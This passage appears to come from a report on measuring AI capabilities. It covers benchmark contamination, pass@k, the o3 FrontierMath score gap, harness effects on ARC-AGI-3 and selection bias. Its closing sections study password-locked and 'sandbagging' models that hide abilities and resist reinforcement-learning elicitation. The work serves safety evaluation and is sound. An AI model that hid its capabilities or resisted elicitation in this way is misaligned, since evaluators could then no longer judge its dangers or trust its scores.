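Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, could also explain any high score on a public benchmark. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-3.5-Turbo submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. They then asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which they interpreted as a sign that the tasks were simply easy. They concluded that OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models started ahead of Gemini.

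If all nine flags came from memory and the final agent had solved all nine tasks, dropping those tasks would leave 72 of 76 solved, which is still 95%. But this check only catches flags that a model can recite. It misses cases where a model remembers how to solve a task and carries out the steps, which would look like skill.

Contamination is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's rise from 26 to 71 tasks, because the model had the same training data in both set-ups. A better agent may let the model use more memorised solutions, but probably not on 45 more tasks. For the same reason, contamination cannot easily create a gap between a developer's and a reviewer's results on the same model. It matters more when they compare different models, or when the safety claim concerns new systems with no published solutions.

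Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) later examined how models obtain their flags in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* They ran six recent models on InterCode-CTF and three other challenge sets, and used AI judges to read the records. Of 1,056 correct flags, 72.9% followed a demonstrated attack, and human reviewers accepted another 10.9% as the product of sound reasoning. Most of the rest, 151 flags, came from tasks that exposed the answer directly. Models recalled or looked up the answer in only 17 cases. In one of these, the model could not download the file it needed, but it called the challenge "well-known" and gave the right flag.

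Recall therefore seems to be a much smaller problem than badly designed tasks, although the count of 17 is a lower bound because the judges could not detect remembered methods. On InterCode-CTF, the median model obtained the flag in 79% of its runs, but only 64% of those flags followed a demonstrated attack. A reviewer who counted only demonstrated attacks would get a much lower score than a developer who counted all flags in the same runs.

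Live contests avoid most contamination because their challenges are new. In *CTFusion* (2026), agents compete in these contests as they happen. According to Milner and colleagues, the agents scored 14.4% on an older, reused set of challenges and 6.3% on live ones. Some of that difference may be because the live challenges were harder.

### After saturation

InterCode-CTF can no longer distinguish between strong models. In Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of the 76 tasks with a simple scaffold, counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Google had used this test, along with harder ones, to argue that models could not fully automate attacks, because a poor result would rule out that ability. A near-perfect result on easy tasks can't support that argument, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The same model solved only 1 of 13 hard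 challenges.

Scores on harder sets have risen in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a pass@1 of 100% on Cybench, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached, and Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated. AISI has built progressively harder tests since 2023 and now uses multi-step simulations such as The Last Ones.

Models can still score low on saturated tests. Milner and colleagues ran Cybench with a different scaffold and a limit of $3 per attempt, and their median model found the flag in only 36% of runs. In at least one run, the model could not reach the system it was meant to attack. Anthropic tested different models, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure under-elicitation. But a reader who saw only the 36% would badly underestimate what the best models could do.

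### Which measure suits which attacker

Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks by whether the attacker can start again. A live network may lock accounts or block an address after a failed attempt, so the attacker may have only one chance, and pass@1 is the right measure. An attacker who has a copy of the target program can reset it and try again, so the right measure is pass@k, with k set by the number of attempts the budget allows.

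The attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle pick the best of k answers. Codex-S, a version of their model with further training, solved 37.7% of problems with one answer each. With 100 answers per problem and a test to identify a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the answer with the highest average probability under the model, it solved only 44.5%. A hacker usually knows when an attack has worked, but an amateur with ten different laboratory protocols may have no safe way to find out which one is correct, so pass@10 would overstate how much the model helps.

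Developers and reviewers have used different values of k. Wei and colleagues list 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 10 for a test of OpenAI's o1 by AISI and its US counterpart. If both parties record how many attempts succeeded on each task, they can use the estimator to calculate scores for the same k. A party with 30 attempts per task can report pass@10 or pass@1 without running more attempts.

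The best settings also depend on k. For one model that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. Wei and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned a model on its own successful runs. Longer training raised pass@1 on the tasks used for training, but lowered pass@k for larger k. A developer who reports pass@k using settings chosen for single attempts may be under-eliciting the model.

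Even a well-measured pass@k can understate the threat, because a real attacker learns from failure. Wei and colleagues gave an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, less than $36 worth of computing time to improve on its baseline pass@1 of 58% on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks. Letting the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt worked best, raising performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline. It worked better than repeating the same attempt.

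A low pass@1 is not always reassuring, even when each target allows only one attempt. An attacker with a 2% chance against each of 1,000 similar networks can expect to break into about 20 of them.

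## A gap too large for chance and still unexplained: o3 on FrontierMath

The testers of the hacking challenges published enough detail to trace most of the rise in scores to particular changes. OpenAI and Epoch AI reported very different scores for OpenAI's o3 on the FrontierMath benchmark, but did not publish enough detail to explain the gap in the same way. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that usually take a specialist several hours. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, and gets one point or none.

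OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. According to a machine transcript, Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, OpenAI's research lead Mark Chen said that all existing models scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test time settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers, rather than during training. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, and that Epoch AI did not know what the higher one meant.

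OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI soon reported that it scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that this matched the lower December figure. Both results are now out of date. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 38% on the problems Epoch AI had used, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a new version from June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

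### Testing two independent scores

An OpenAI researcher's thread, quoted in *o3, Oh My*, identifies OpenAI's problem set as the version of 26 November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, that set had 180 problems, while Epoch AI tested the released model on 290. Without results for individual problems, only the two averages can be compared. If the scores are independent, their variances add up:

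SE of the gap = √( 0.25 × 0.75 / 180 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 290 ) = 0.037

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a number called z:

z = (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.037 = 4.1

If there were no real difference, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, and beyond 4.1 only about once in 20,000 repetitions. The 95% interval for the gap is 8 to 22 points. Another common version of the test uses a single success rate for both scores, which here is about 74 correct answers out of 470, or 15.7%. That gives a standard error of 3.5 points and a z of 4.3, so both versions lead to the same conclusion.

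The test assumes that the two problem sets are independent random samples from the same pool. They are probably not independent, because many problems must have been in both sets, but that only makes the test too cautious. The common-pool assumption matters more. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that models solve more problems in the benchmark's lower difficulty tiers. If the older set contained a larger share of easy problems, the same model in the same scaffold would score higher on it, and z could be large without any difference in elicitation.

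An easier set could explain at most 6 of the 15 points if all 180 older problems were still in the later set. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were to older problems, the released model would have scored 29 out of 180, or 16%, on OpenAI's set. That is still 9 points below 25%, and by Wang's approximation, two runs of one model on the same 180 problems would differ by no more than about 6 points 95% of the time. An easier set could explain more of the gap if Epoch AI had removed or replaced some of the older problems.

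### Why a large z does not identify the cause

Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's runs, suggested that the gap may have arisen because OpenAI used a more powerful internal scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different subset of the problems. Crouse (2025) adds in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model.

A z of 4 makes chance very unlikely but provides almost no evidence about which of these reasons is right. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. A better scaffold, more compute and a stronger prerelease model could each have produced a gap of 15 points, so the gap barely changes the odds between them. Repeating both tests many times would raise z further but would not help identify the cause.

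The difficulty is easiest to see in a table of the two models and the two set-ups:

| Model | OpenAI's strongest set-up | Epoch AI's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| December preview | over 25% | no result |
| Released o3 | no result | about 10% |

The two results come from different models and different set-ups, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the gap. The released model could be as good as the preview and Epoch AI's set-up much weaker, or the set-ups could be equally good and the released model much worse.

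There is good evidence that the preview and released versions of o3 differed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed this and said it had tuned the released version for chat and product use. On ARC Prize's benchmark of visual puzzles, the preview scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with much more, while the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize ran all these tests itself, so a difference in skill between testers can't explain the drop. But OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released model did not offer the preview's level of compute, and that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The drop therefore doesn't show how much the change of model would matter on FrontierMath.

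The two scores in OpenAI's own announcement suggest that the settings mattered a great deal. If both came from the same preview model on the same problems, changing the settings alone moved the score by at least 15 points. Compute is an obvious possible cause, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview's stronger configuration used 172 times as much compute as the weaker one on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Glazer's list of possible reasons for the higher FrontierMath score also includes tools, scaffolding and majority voting, in which the model answers a problem many times and submits its most common answer. Majority voting can turn a 30% chance of being right per attempt into near-certainty if the wrong answers are all different. If OpenAI used it, the two parties also measured different quantities.

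Epoch AI's token limit may have held the released model back. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens, because models were increasingly exceeding it. The old limit was therefore presumably about 100,000 tokens, including everything the model read. As with the simulated network attacks, such a limit hides any success that would have come later.

Faulty runs are a poor explanation for the gap. Epoch AI sometimes marked problems wrong because of repeated API errors, including 7% of problems for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't report this happening with o3. Errors alone would have had to spoil 60% of the runs to lower a score of 25% to 10%.

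### What would have separated the explanations

Per-problem results for both sets would have shown how much the choice of problems mattered. The two parties could then have made a paired comparison on the problems they both used.

OpenAI could have tested the compute explanation by recording how many tokens o3 had used when it submitted each correct answer. If o3 had solved 10% of the problems within Epoch AI's limit of 100,000 tokens and another 15% only later, the limit would be the likely cause of the gap. If most of the correct answers had come early, the limit could not have mattered much. With majority voting, OpenAI would have needed to count the tokens in all the answers, not just the one it submitted.

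The most useful missing result is the released model's score at OpenAI's December settings, ideally on the same 180 problems. A score near 25% would show that the set-up caused the gap, and a score near 10% would point to the change of model. A score in between would show roughly how much each contributed. Only OpenAI could have done this run, because outsiders lacked its scaffold and the same amount of compute. Even the highest public setting was hard to test. ARC Prize ran the released o3 at high reasoning effort and got answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, disproportionately the easy ones.

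### The same pattern with o3-mini

A similar gap had already appeared with a smaller model. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that o3-mini at high reasoning effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool. It called the figure provisional. Epoch AI got 11% from o3-mini at the same effort level. If OpenAI used 180 problems again, z is about 5.3.

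Two explanations look weaker here than they did for o3. OpenAI reported a score of over 28% on the hardest tier alone, so even a set made up entirely of such problems would have given far more than 11%. Access to Python alone doesn't explain the gap either, because Epoch AI's scaffold also let models run Python. OpenAI may, however, have provided better tools or encouraged the model to use them more.

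What Epoch AI saw of OpenAI's run is consistent with the explanation that OpenAI used more compute. Glazer read some of the model's reasoning and found it extremely long. The model often caught its own errors and went back until it found a solution it was confident in. The post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* had argued that better elicitation would probably not help o3-mini much on competition problems that require proofs, but its author added a correction after hearing from Glazer.

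But reading long solutions doesn't show how many of them the model would have lost under a tighter limit. *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) reports that OpenAI sent Epoch AI only 29 records of the model's reasoning, without the code or tools behind the run. Thirteen of the 29 (45%) ended in a correct answer, so the selection may have been more favourable than the run as a whole. Epoch AI could not use this material to reconstruct the score or repeat the test.

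### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI might also have scored higher because it had the problems in advance. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, and has the solutions to all but 50, a holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalising in January 2025. OpenAI was to receive only the questions in that set. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's support until the day of the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about it.

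If OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, its score would partly reflect memory. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did so. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI says that the two organisations had a verbal agreement not to use the material for training. Glazer, quoted there, personally thought the score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had done an independent test.

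Memorisation also explains the December scores poorly. A model needs little computing power to repeat an answer it has memorised, so the preview should have done well at the weaker setting too. Commenters on the same post raised a milder problem that is easier to imagine. Developers who can run a benchmark whenever they like may choose the model version or scaffold that scores best on it. This would not break an agreement about training, and it could raise OpenAI's score without improving the result in Epoch AI's scaffold. Again, this is only a possibility.

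If a model does much worse on the 50 holdout problems than on others of similar difficulty, prior access probably helped it. This check is not very sensitive. For a model that scores 25% on the other 250 problems, it would probably detect a fall to 10% on the holdout but would usually miss a fall to 18%. Epoch AI's test of the released o3 did not make this comparison. The 290 problems it used were "private" in that the public could not see them, but OpenAI had access to most of them.

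### Who under-elicited the model?

Epoch AI's score was lower than OpenAI's, so weak elicitation can explain the gap only if it was on Epoch AI's side. Whether Epoch AI's 10% counts as under-elicited depends on which users the claim is about. Glazer was fairly sure that no publicly accessible method could get the higher scores out of the models. The 10% may therefore be a fair estimate of what ordinary customers can get, but it could be much too low for OpenAI's own staff or for a government that has stolen the model.

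A safety reviewer would normally expect the developer to have the lower score, because a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can delay a release, which gives the developer less reason to try hard. A high score in mathematics helps to sell a model, so OpenAI had strong reason to elicit as much as it could. A developer could use its best scaffold and a large amount of compute for a product announcement, then use ordinary settings for a safety test, and report both scores truthfully. A reviewer can look for this by comparing the settings of the safety tests with those behind the developer's best advertised results. Different settings can produce very different scores. In the o3-mini announcement, OpenAI reports 39% on SWE-bench Verified with a public scaffold and 61% with an internal one meant to elicit as much as possible.

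## One model, two scaffolds: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, whereas no outsider could run o3 in both of the set-ups behind its FrontierMath scores. ARC Prize published the results on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

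The benchmark, which *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes, consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Official scores come from 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish. For each level the model completes, it earns

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human player needed and a is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets only 25% for the level. If it forgets what it has learned and has to explore again, it loses points even when it eventually wins.

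### What the two harnesses do

The main difference between the harnesses is what the model can remember from one action to the next. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it writes in its visible replies, but not its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, as a result, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh before every action. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

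The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's own provider has built into its API. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which means summarising a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
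|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Each headline score is that harness's best result, and the two scores come from different effort levels. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points.

ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so we can't measure run-to-run variance directly. But each game's score lies between 0 and 1, so the variance can't exceed s(1 − s), where s is the average score. With 55 games, the standard error is at most 6.5 points for the 62.7% score and 1.6 points for the 98.6% score, so the standard error of the gap between them is at most 6.7 points. The gap is 35.9 points, more than five times that, so chance can't explain it.

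### Why this comparison identifies a cause

Unlike the two parties that tested o3, ARC Prize changed only the harness and kept the model, games, scoring rule and effort level the same. The harness must therefore have caused nearly all of the gap. Two evaluators who each ran one harness might have got the same two scores, but before attributing the gap to the harness, they would have had to rule out differences in model version, infrastructure faults and how they counted runs.

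The comparison doesn't show which part of the harness mattered, because the adapter changes several things at once. Separating them would take two more tests, one with retained reasoning but no compaction and one with the reverse. OpenAI noticed improvements in Sol's play from each setting, but published a score only for the two together.

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra had little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points, so compaction or some other difference between the interfaces probably matters a lot. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

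### Which score to use

ARC Prize considers the two harnesses to measure different things and now reports both results. The Standard harness is meant for comparing models, which works only if both scores come from it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but the mixed comparison overstates it by including the effect of the harness.

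OpenAI had already caused a similar confusion in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3%, achieved with retained reasoning and compaction, with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI had used its own harness and the 25 public games, while the score for Opus 5 came from the official harness and the unpublished games. The choice of games matters too, since Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones in the official harness.

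However, using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, so a harness that discards it may hold them back more than it does other companies' models. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general API settings available to every customer are acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses built with knowledge of the benchmark.

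The higher score is the right one for a safety claim, because an attacker has no reason to handicap a model for the sake of a fair comparison with its rivals. The adapter was also cheaper, at $17,332 for the run at maximum effort compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness. A developer who based an inability claim on the 62.7% score would have under-elicited the model even for attackers with little skill or money, who could do much better by using two documented settings.

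### Scaffolds that made less difference

Few published scaffold effects are as large as this one. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. It recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code to find out what the best models can do. OpenAI reports that its Responses API, the interface it used to triple Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, improves SWE-bench Verified results by at most 3%. Memory between requests may matter less in programming, where an agent can reread the files it has changed.

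In other comparisons, most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model. The 95% interval excluded zero only for the largest difference, although tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared a vendor's own harness with a neutral one on 80 tasks for each of two models. The 95% intervals for the vendor's advantage ran from −10.1 to +7.6 points for one model and from −4.3 to +6.8 for the other. Their midpoints are each about one task in 80, in opposite directions, but the intervals are wide enough to include a real difference of several points.

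METR (2026) tested whether its simple general-purpose scaffolds were under-eliciting models in its time-horizon measurements. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and have optimised them for their own models. METR therefore measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and observations. It also measured GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step.

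METR compared the scaffolds with a bootstrap, recalculating both time horizons each time it resampled the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the evidence leans towards Triframe, METR's scaffold. Neither difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level, which would require a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

METR also checked whether it had tested the commercial scaffolds fairly. It re-scored answers that the grading code had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary time horizon. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering the user further help, although no user was present, and METR suggests that both products may do less well without the human supervision they were designed for. More prompting against giving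 up early might have helped them moderately. These results make a large loss from METR's scaffolds unlikely, but they don't show that the scaffolds are equally good, because the bootstrap shares don't show how large a difference METR could have missed.

### A stronger model mistaken for a better scaffold

When a new scaffold is introduced with a new model, the scaffold can easily get credit for the model's ability. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) examines this problem on 104 web-hacking challenges. Several research groups had built elaborate systems for such tasks, with specialised agents, memory and methods for searching through possible attacks. One of these systems, PentestGPT V2, had a reported score of 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. Ordinary Codex, which has no special security features, averaged 67.3% with GPT-5. This comparison would suggest that the specialised design added about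 24 points.

However, the average for the same Codex scaffold rose to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5, slightly above the specialised system's 91%. The spending limit per task also rose, but GPT-5.5 still solved 89 of the 104 tasks within GPT-5's $0.75 limit.

Comparisons using the closest available model show a smaller advantage for the specialised systems. MAPTA scored 76.9% with GPT-5, 9.6 points more than Codex. PentestGPT V2 led by about 5.2 points with GPT-5.2. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of two passes, but it solved 22 tasks in only one of the two. That implies a run-to-run standard error of 3.2 points for one pass. If MAPTA's score came from a single pass with similar variance, its lead is about 2.5 standard errors. By Wang's approximation, PentestGPT V2's lead is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance.

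These leads are weaker evidence about scaffolds than ARC Prize's experiment, because the specialised systems' scores came from other researchers' published results and about 40 of the challenges needed repairs before Codex could attempt them. The study's own tests with GPT-5 are better controlled. In the first pass, Codex solved 13 more tasks than a similar agent called OpenCode (p = 0.015) and 12 more than another called Pi (p = 0.023). Adding security-specific instructions to Codex did not improve its results and seems to have made them worse.

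### Why the best of several scores is too high

A reviewer looking for under-elicitation should try several set-ups, as a serious attacker would. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, and the bias grows with the number of set-ups tried. Suppose a reviewer tries five equally good set-ups, each with a true score of 30% and a standard error of 3 points, which is roughly the run-to-run error for 100 tasks with one run each. The highest score will exceed 30% unless all five fall below 30%, which has a probability of 1 in 32.

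If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected overstatement is

expected overstatement = c × standard error

where c is the expected value of the highest of several draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Set-ups tried | c | Overstatement with a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
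| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 points |

The reviewer would therefore report about 33.5% on average, with no improvement in elicitation. Suppose the developer ran one equally good set-up once. An ordinary test at the 5% level would wrongly find the reviewer's best-of-five score significantly higher about 9% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the reviewer had also tried only one set-up.

TNW quotes Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, who use "benchmaxxing" to describe re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. Astra's launch may be a small example. According to TNW, OpenAI's draft for journalists gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, which matches the adapter's result at maximum effort. OpenAI later advertised 99.9%, the result at high effort. Each level had only one run of 55 games, so the 1.3-point difference could easily be luck. The 35.9-point gap between the harnesses doesn't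 have this problem, because both were run at the same effort level.

The overstatement is largest when the set-ups are equally good. If one is far better than the rest, it will score highest even in an unlucky run, so its score will be about right on average. *Baselines Before Architecture* chose Codex because it had scored highest of the three agents, but Codex led by at least 12 tasks and scored the same in both passes, so the overstatement was probably small.

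### Re-running the winner and holding tasks back

The simplest remedy is to run the winning set-up again on the same tasks and report only the new score. The new run isn't selected for its high score, so its expected score in the example is 30%. Averaging the two runs would keep half of the overstatement, about 1.7 points.

Re-running a set-up on the same tasks averages out run-to-run variance but doesn't correct for the choice of tasks. A set-up may have scored higher because it happened to suit these particular tasks, or because the reviewer kept adjusting it until it did. Epoch AI warns of this risk when testers customise a harness for each model. Such a set-up would score just as high again on the same tasks but do worse on new ones.

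To avoid this, the reviewer can divide the tasks before starting, keeping closely related tasks in the same half. With 100 tasks, the reviewer might use 50 for development, trying all five set-ups on them and adjusting the set-ups freely. The reviewer then chooses one set-up, fixes all its settings, and scores it only once on the 50 held-out tasks. A reviewer who sees the held-out score, changes the set-up and tests again has begun to select on those tasks too.

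Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise. With 50 held-out tasks and one run each, the run-to-run standard error rises from 3 points to 4.2. Running each one twice brings it back to 3, but with fewer tasks the score is still a less certain estimate of performance on new tasks.

ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score was 0.0% with and without it. Neither game was among the three used for development, so the harness did carry over to one unseen game, although ARC Prize concluded that gains from specially built harnesses don't carry over to such games. An average over all the unseen games would show how much the harness helped overall.

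Such a test is especially important for elaborate scaffolds. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* found that simple baselines matched or beat much more sophisticated automated methods for designing agent scaffolds.

If the reviewer suspects that the developer's elicitation was weak, the developer's set-up should also be run on the held-out tasks, with the same model version and over the same period, so that the reviewer can compare the two set-ups task by task. If the reviewer's set-up scores higher by more than chance would explain, that would be evidence that the developer's set-up under-elicited the model.

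## Tests in which the hidden capability is known

Comparing two set-ups on held-out tasks can't show how much more a third would have got out of the model. The true ceiling is unknown for every model in the cases so far, so nobody can say how often careful reviewers miss it. To measure how often they do, a tester needs a model with a hidden ability of known size.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models of this kind. They trained each one to answer well when the prompt contains a certain phrase, the password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is the ceiling, and the score without it is what an ordinary tester would see. The password must not help with the task itself. A French–English dictionary in the prompt, for example, would supply the ability to translate instead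 of revealing it. Anyone can then try to raise the model's score without the password, and the result has a natural measure:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

### What fine-tuning recovered

Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks and tried to unlock the models' hidden capabilities by fine-tuning them on demonstrations of good answers. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

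| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weaker model it imitates | Good demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | often 1 for most of the gap |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | often 1 for most of the gap |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | never reached the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | a few hundred |

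Outside MMLU, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions probably need more demonstrations because the model learns much less from a single letter than from a full written solution.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. On the task of explaining errors, the locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference answers well. Its score came very close to the ceiling when Greenblatt and colleagues instead used answers from the strong model that the lock was hiding, but a real reviewer wouldn't have those. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their ceilings. This is a problem when testing models that surpass the people or models available to write demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic elicited Claude 3's hacking and weapons-related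 abilities with demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognise and reward correct answers. This recovered most of the gap for code but worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model, imitating Pythia-1B, produced too few correct solutions to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) later showed that reinforcement learning can also fail to elicit capabilities from models trained to resist it.

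Later work has extended the 2024 experiments, which used small models. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on grade-school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on average. A recovery above 100% means the fine-tuned model beat its own score with the password. They repeated the work with three to six seeds per model. For the largest model, recovery was 100% with almost no spread, but for Gemma-2-2B it was 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

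Fine-tuning did much worse on a type of lock designed to resist elicitation, recovering at most 19% of the gap. The ability was still there, since the password restored the score to within 4 points of the original model's. Le and colleagues also found that scoring only the chosen answer can overstate recovery. On a published model with this harder lock, their method, which edits the model's internal activations as it runs, seemed to close 89% of the gap when scored that way. But much of the text the model then wrote was incoherent, and they put the genuine recovery at 35%.

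### Using a locked model as a positive control

Chemists check a test by running it on a positive control, a sample they know contains the substance. A reviewer can use a password-locked model the same way, by applying the full elicitation procedure without the password and measuring how much of the hidden capability it recovers.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success on a control means little if the model gives up its ability too easily, and failure means little if the model never had the ability. The second problem is easy to check with the password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) required the password to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points on 100 samples, with p < 0.05 on McNemar's test. The exact version of that test is the sign test from the ten-task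 example. A ten-point rise passes it only if the password turns no more than five successes into failures.

The first problem is harder. Greenblatt and colleagues found that on two of their four tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the *weak* model's answers slightly raised the score, although those answers didn't demonstrate the hidden ability. A reviewer could include this dummy training as a second check. If it unlocks the ability as well as the real procedure does, the control is too fragile to be useful.

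Suppose a reviewer has five locked models, each scoring 20% without the password and 60% with it. The reviewer carries out the whole procedure afresh on each, and the scores rise to 51%, 53%, 54%, 55% and 57%. The recoveries are then 77.5%, 82.5%, 85%, 87.5% and 92.5%, with an average of 85% and a standard deviation of 5.6 points. If recoveries follow a bell curve, the lower 95% limit for the next model of the same kind is

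85 − 2.13 × 5.6 × √(1 + 1/5) = 72%

where 2.13 is the value from the t-distribution for five measurements, and the square root allows for the variation of the next model as well as the uncertainty in the average.

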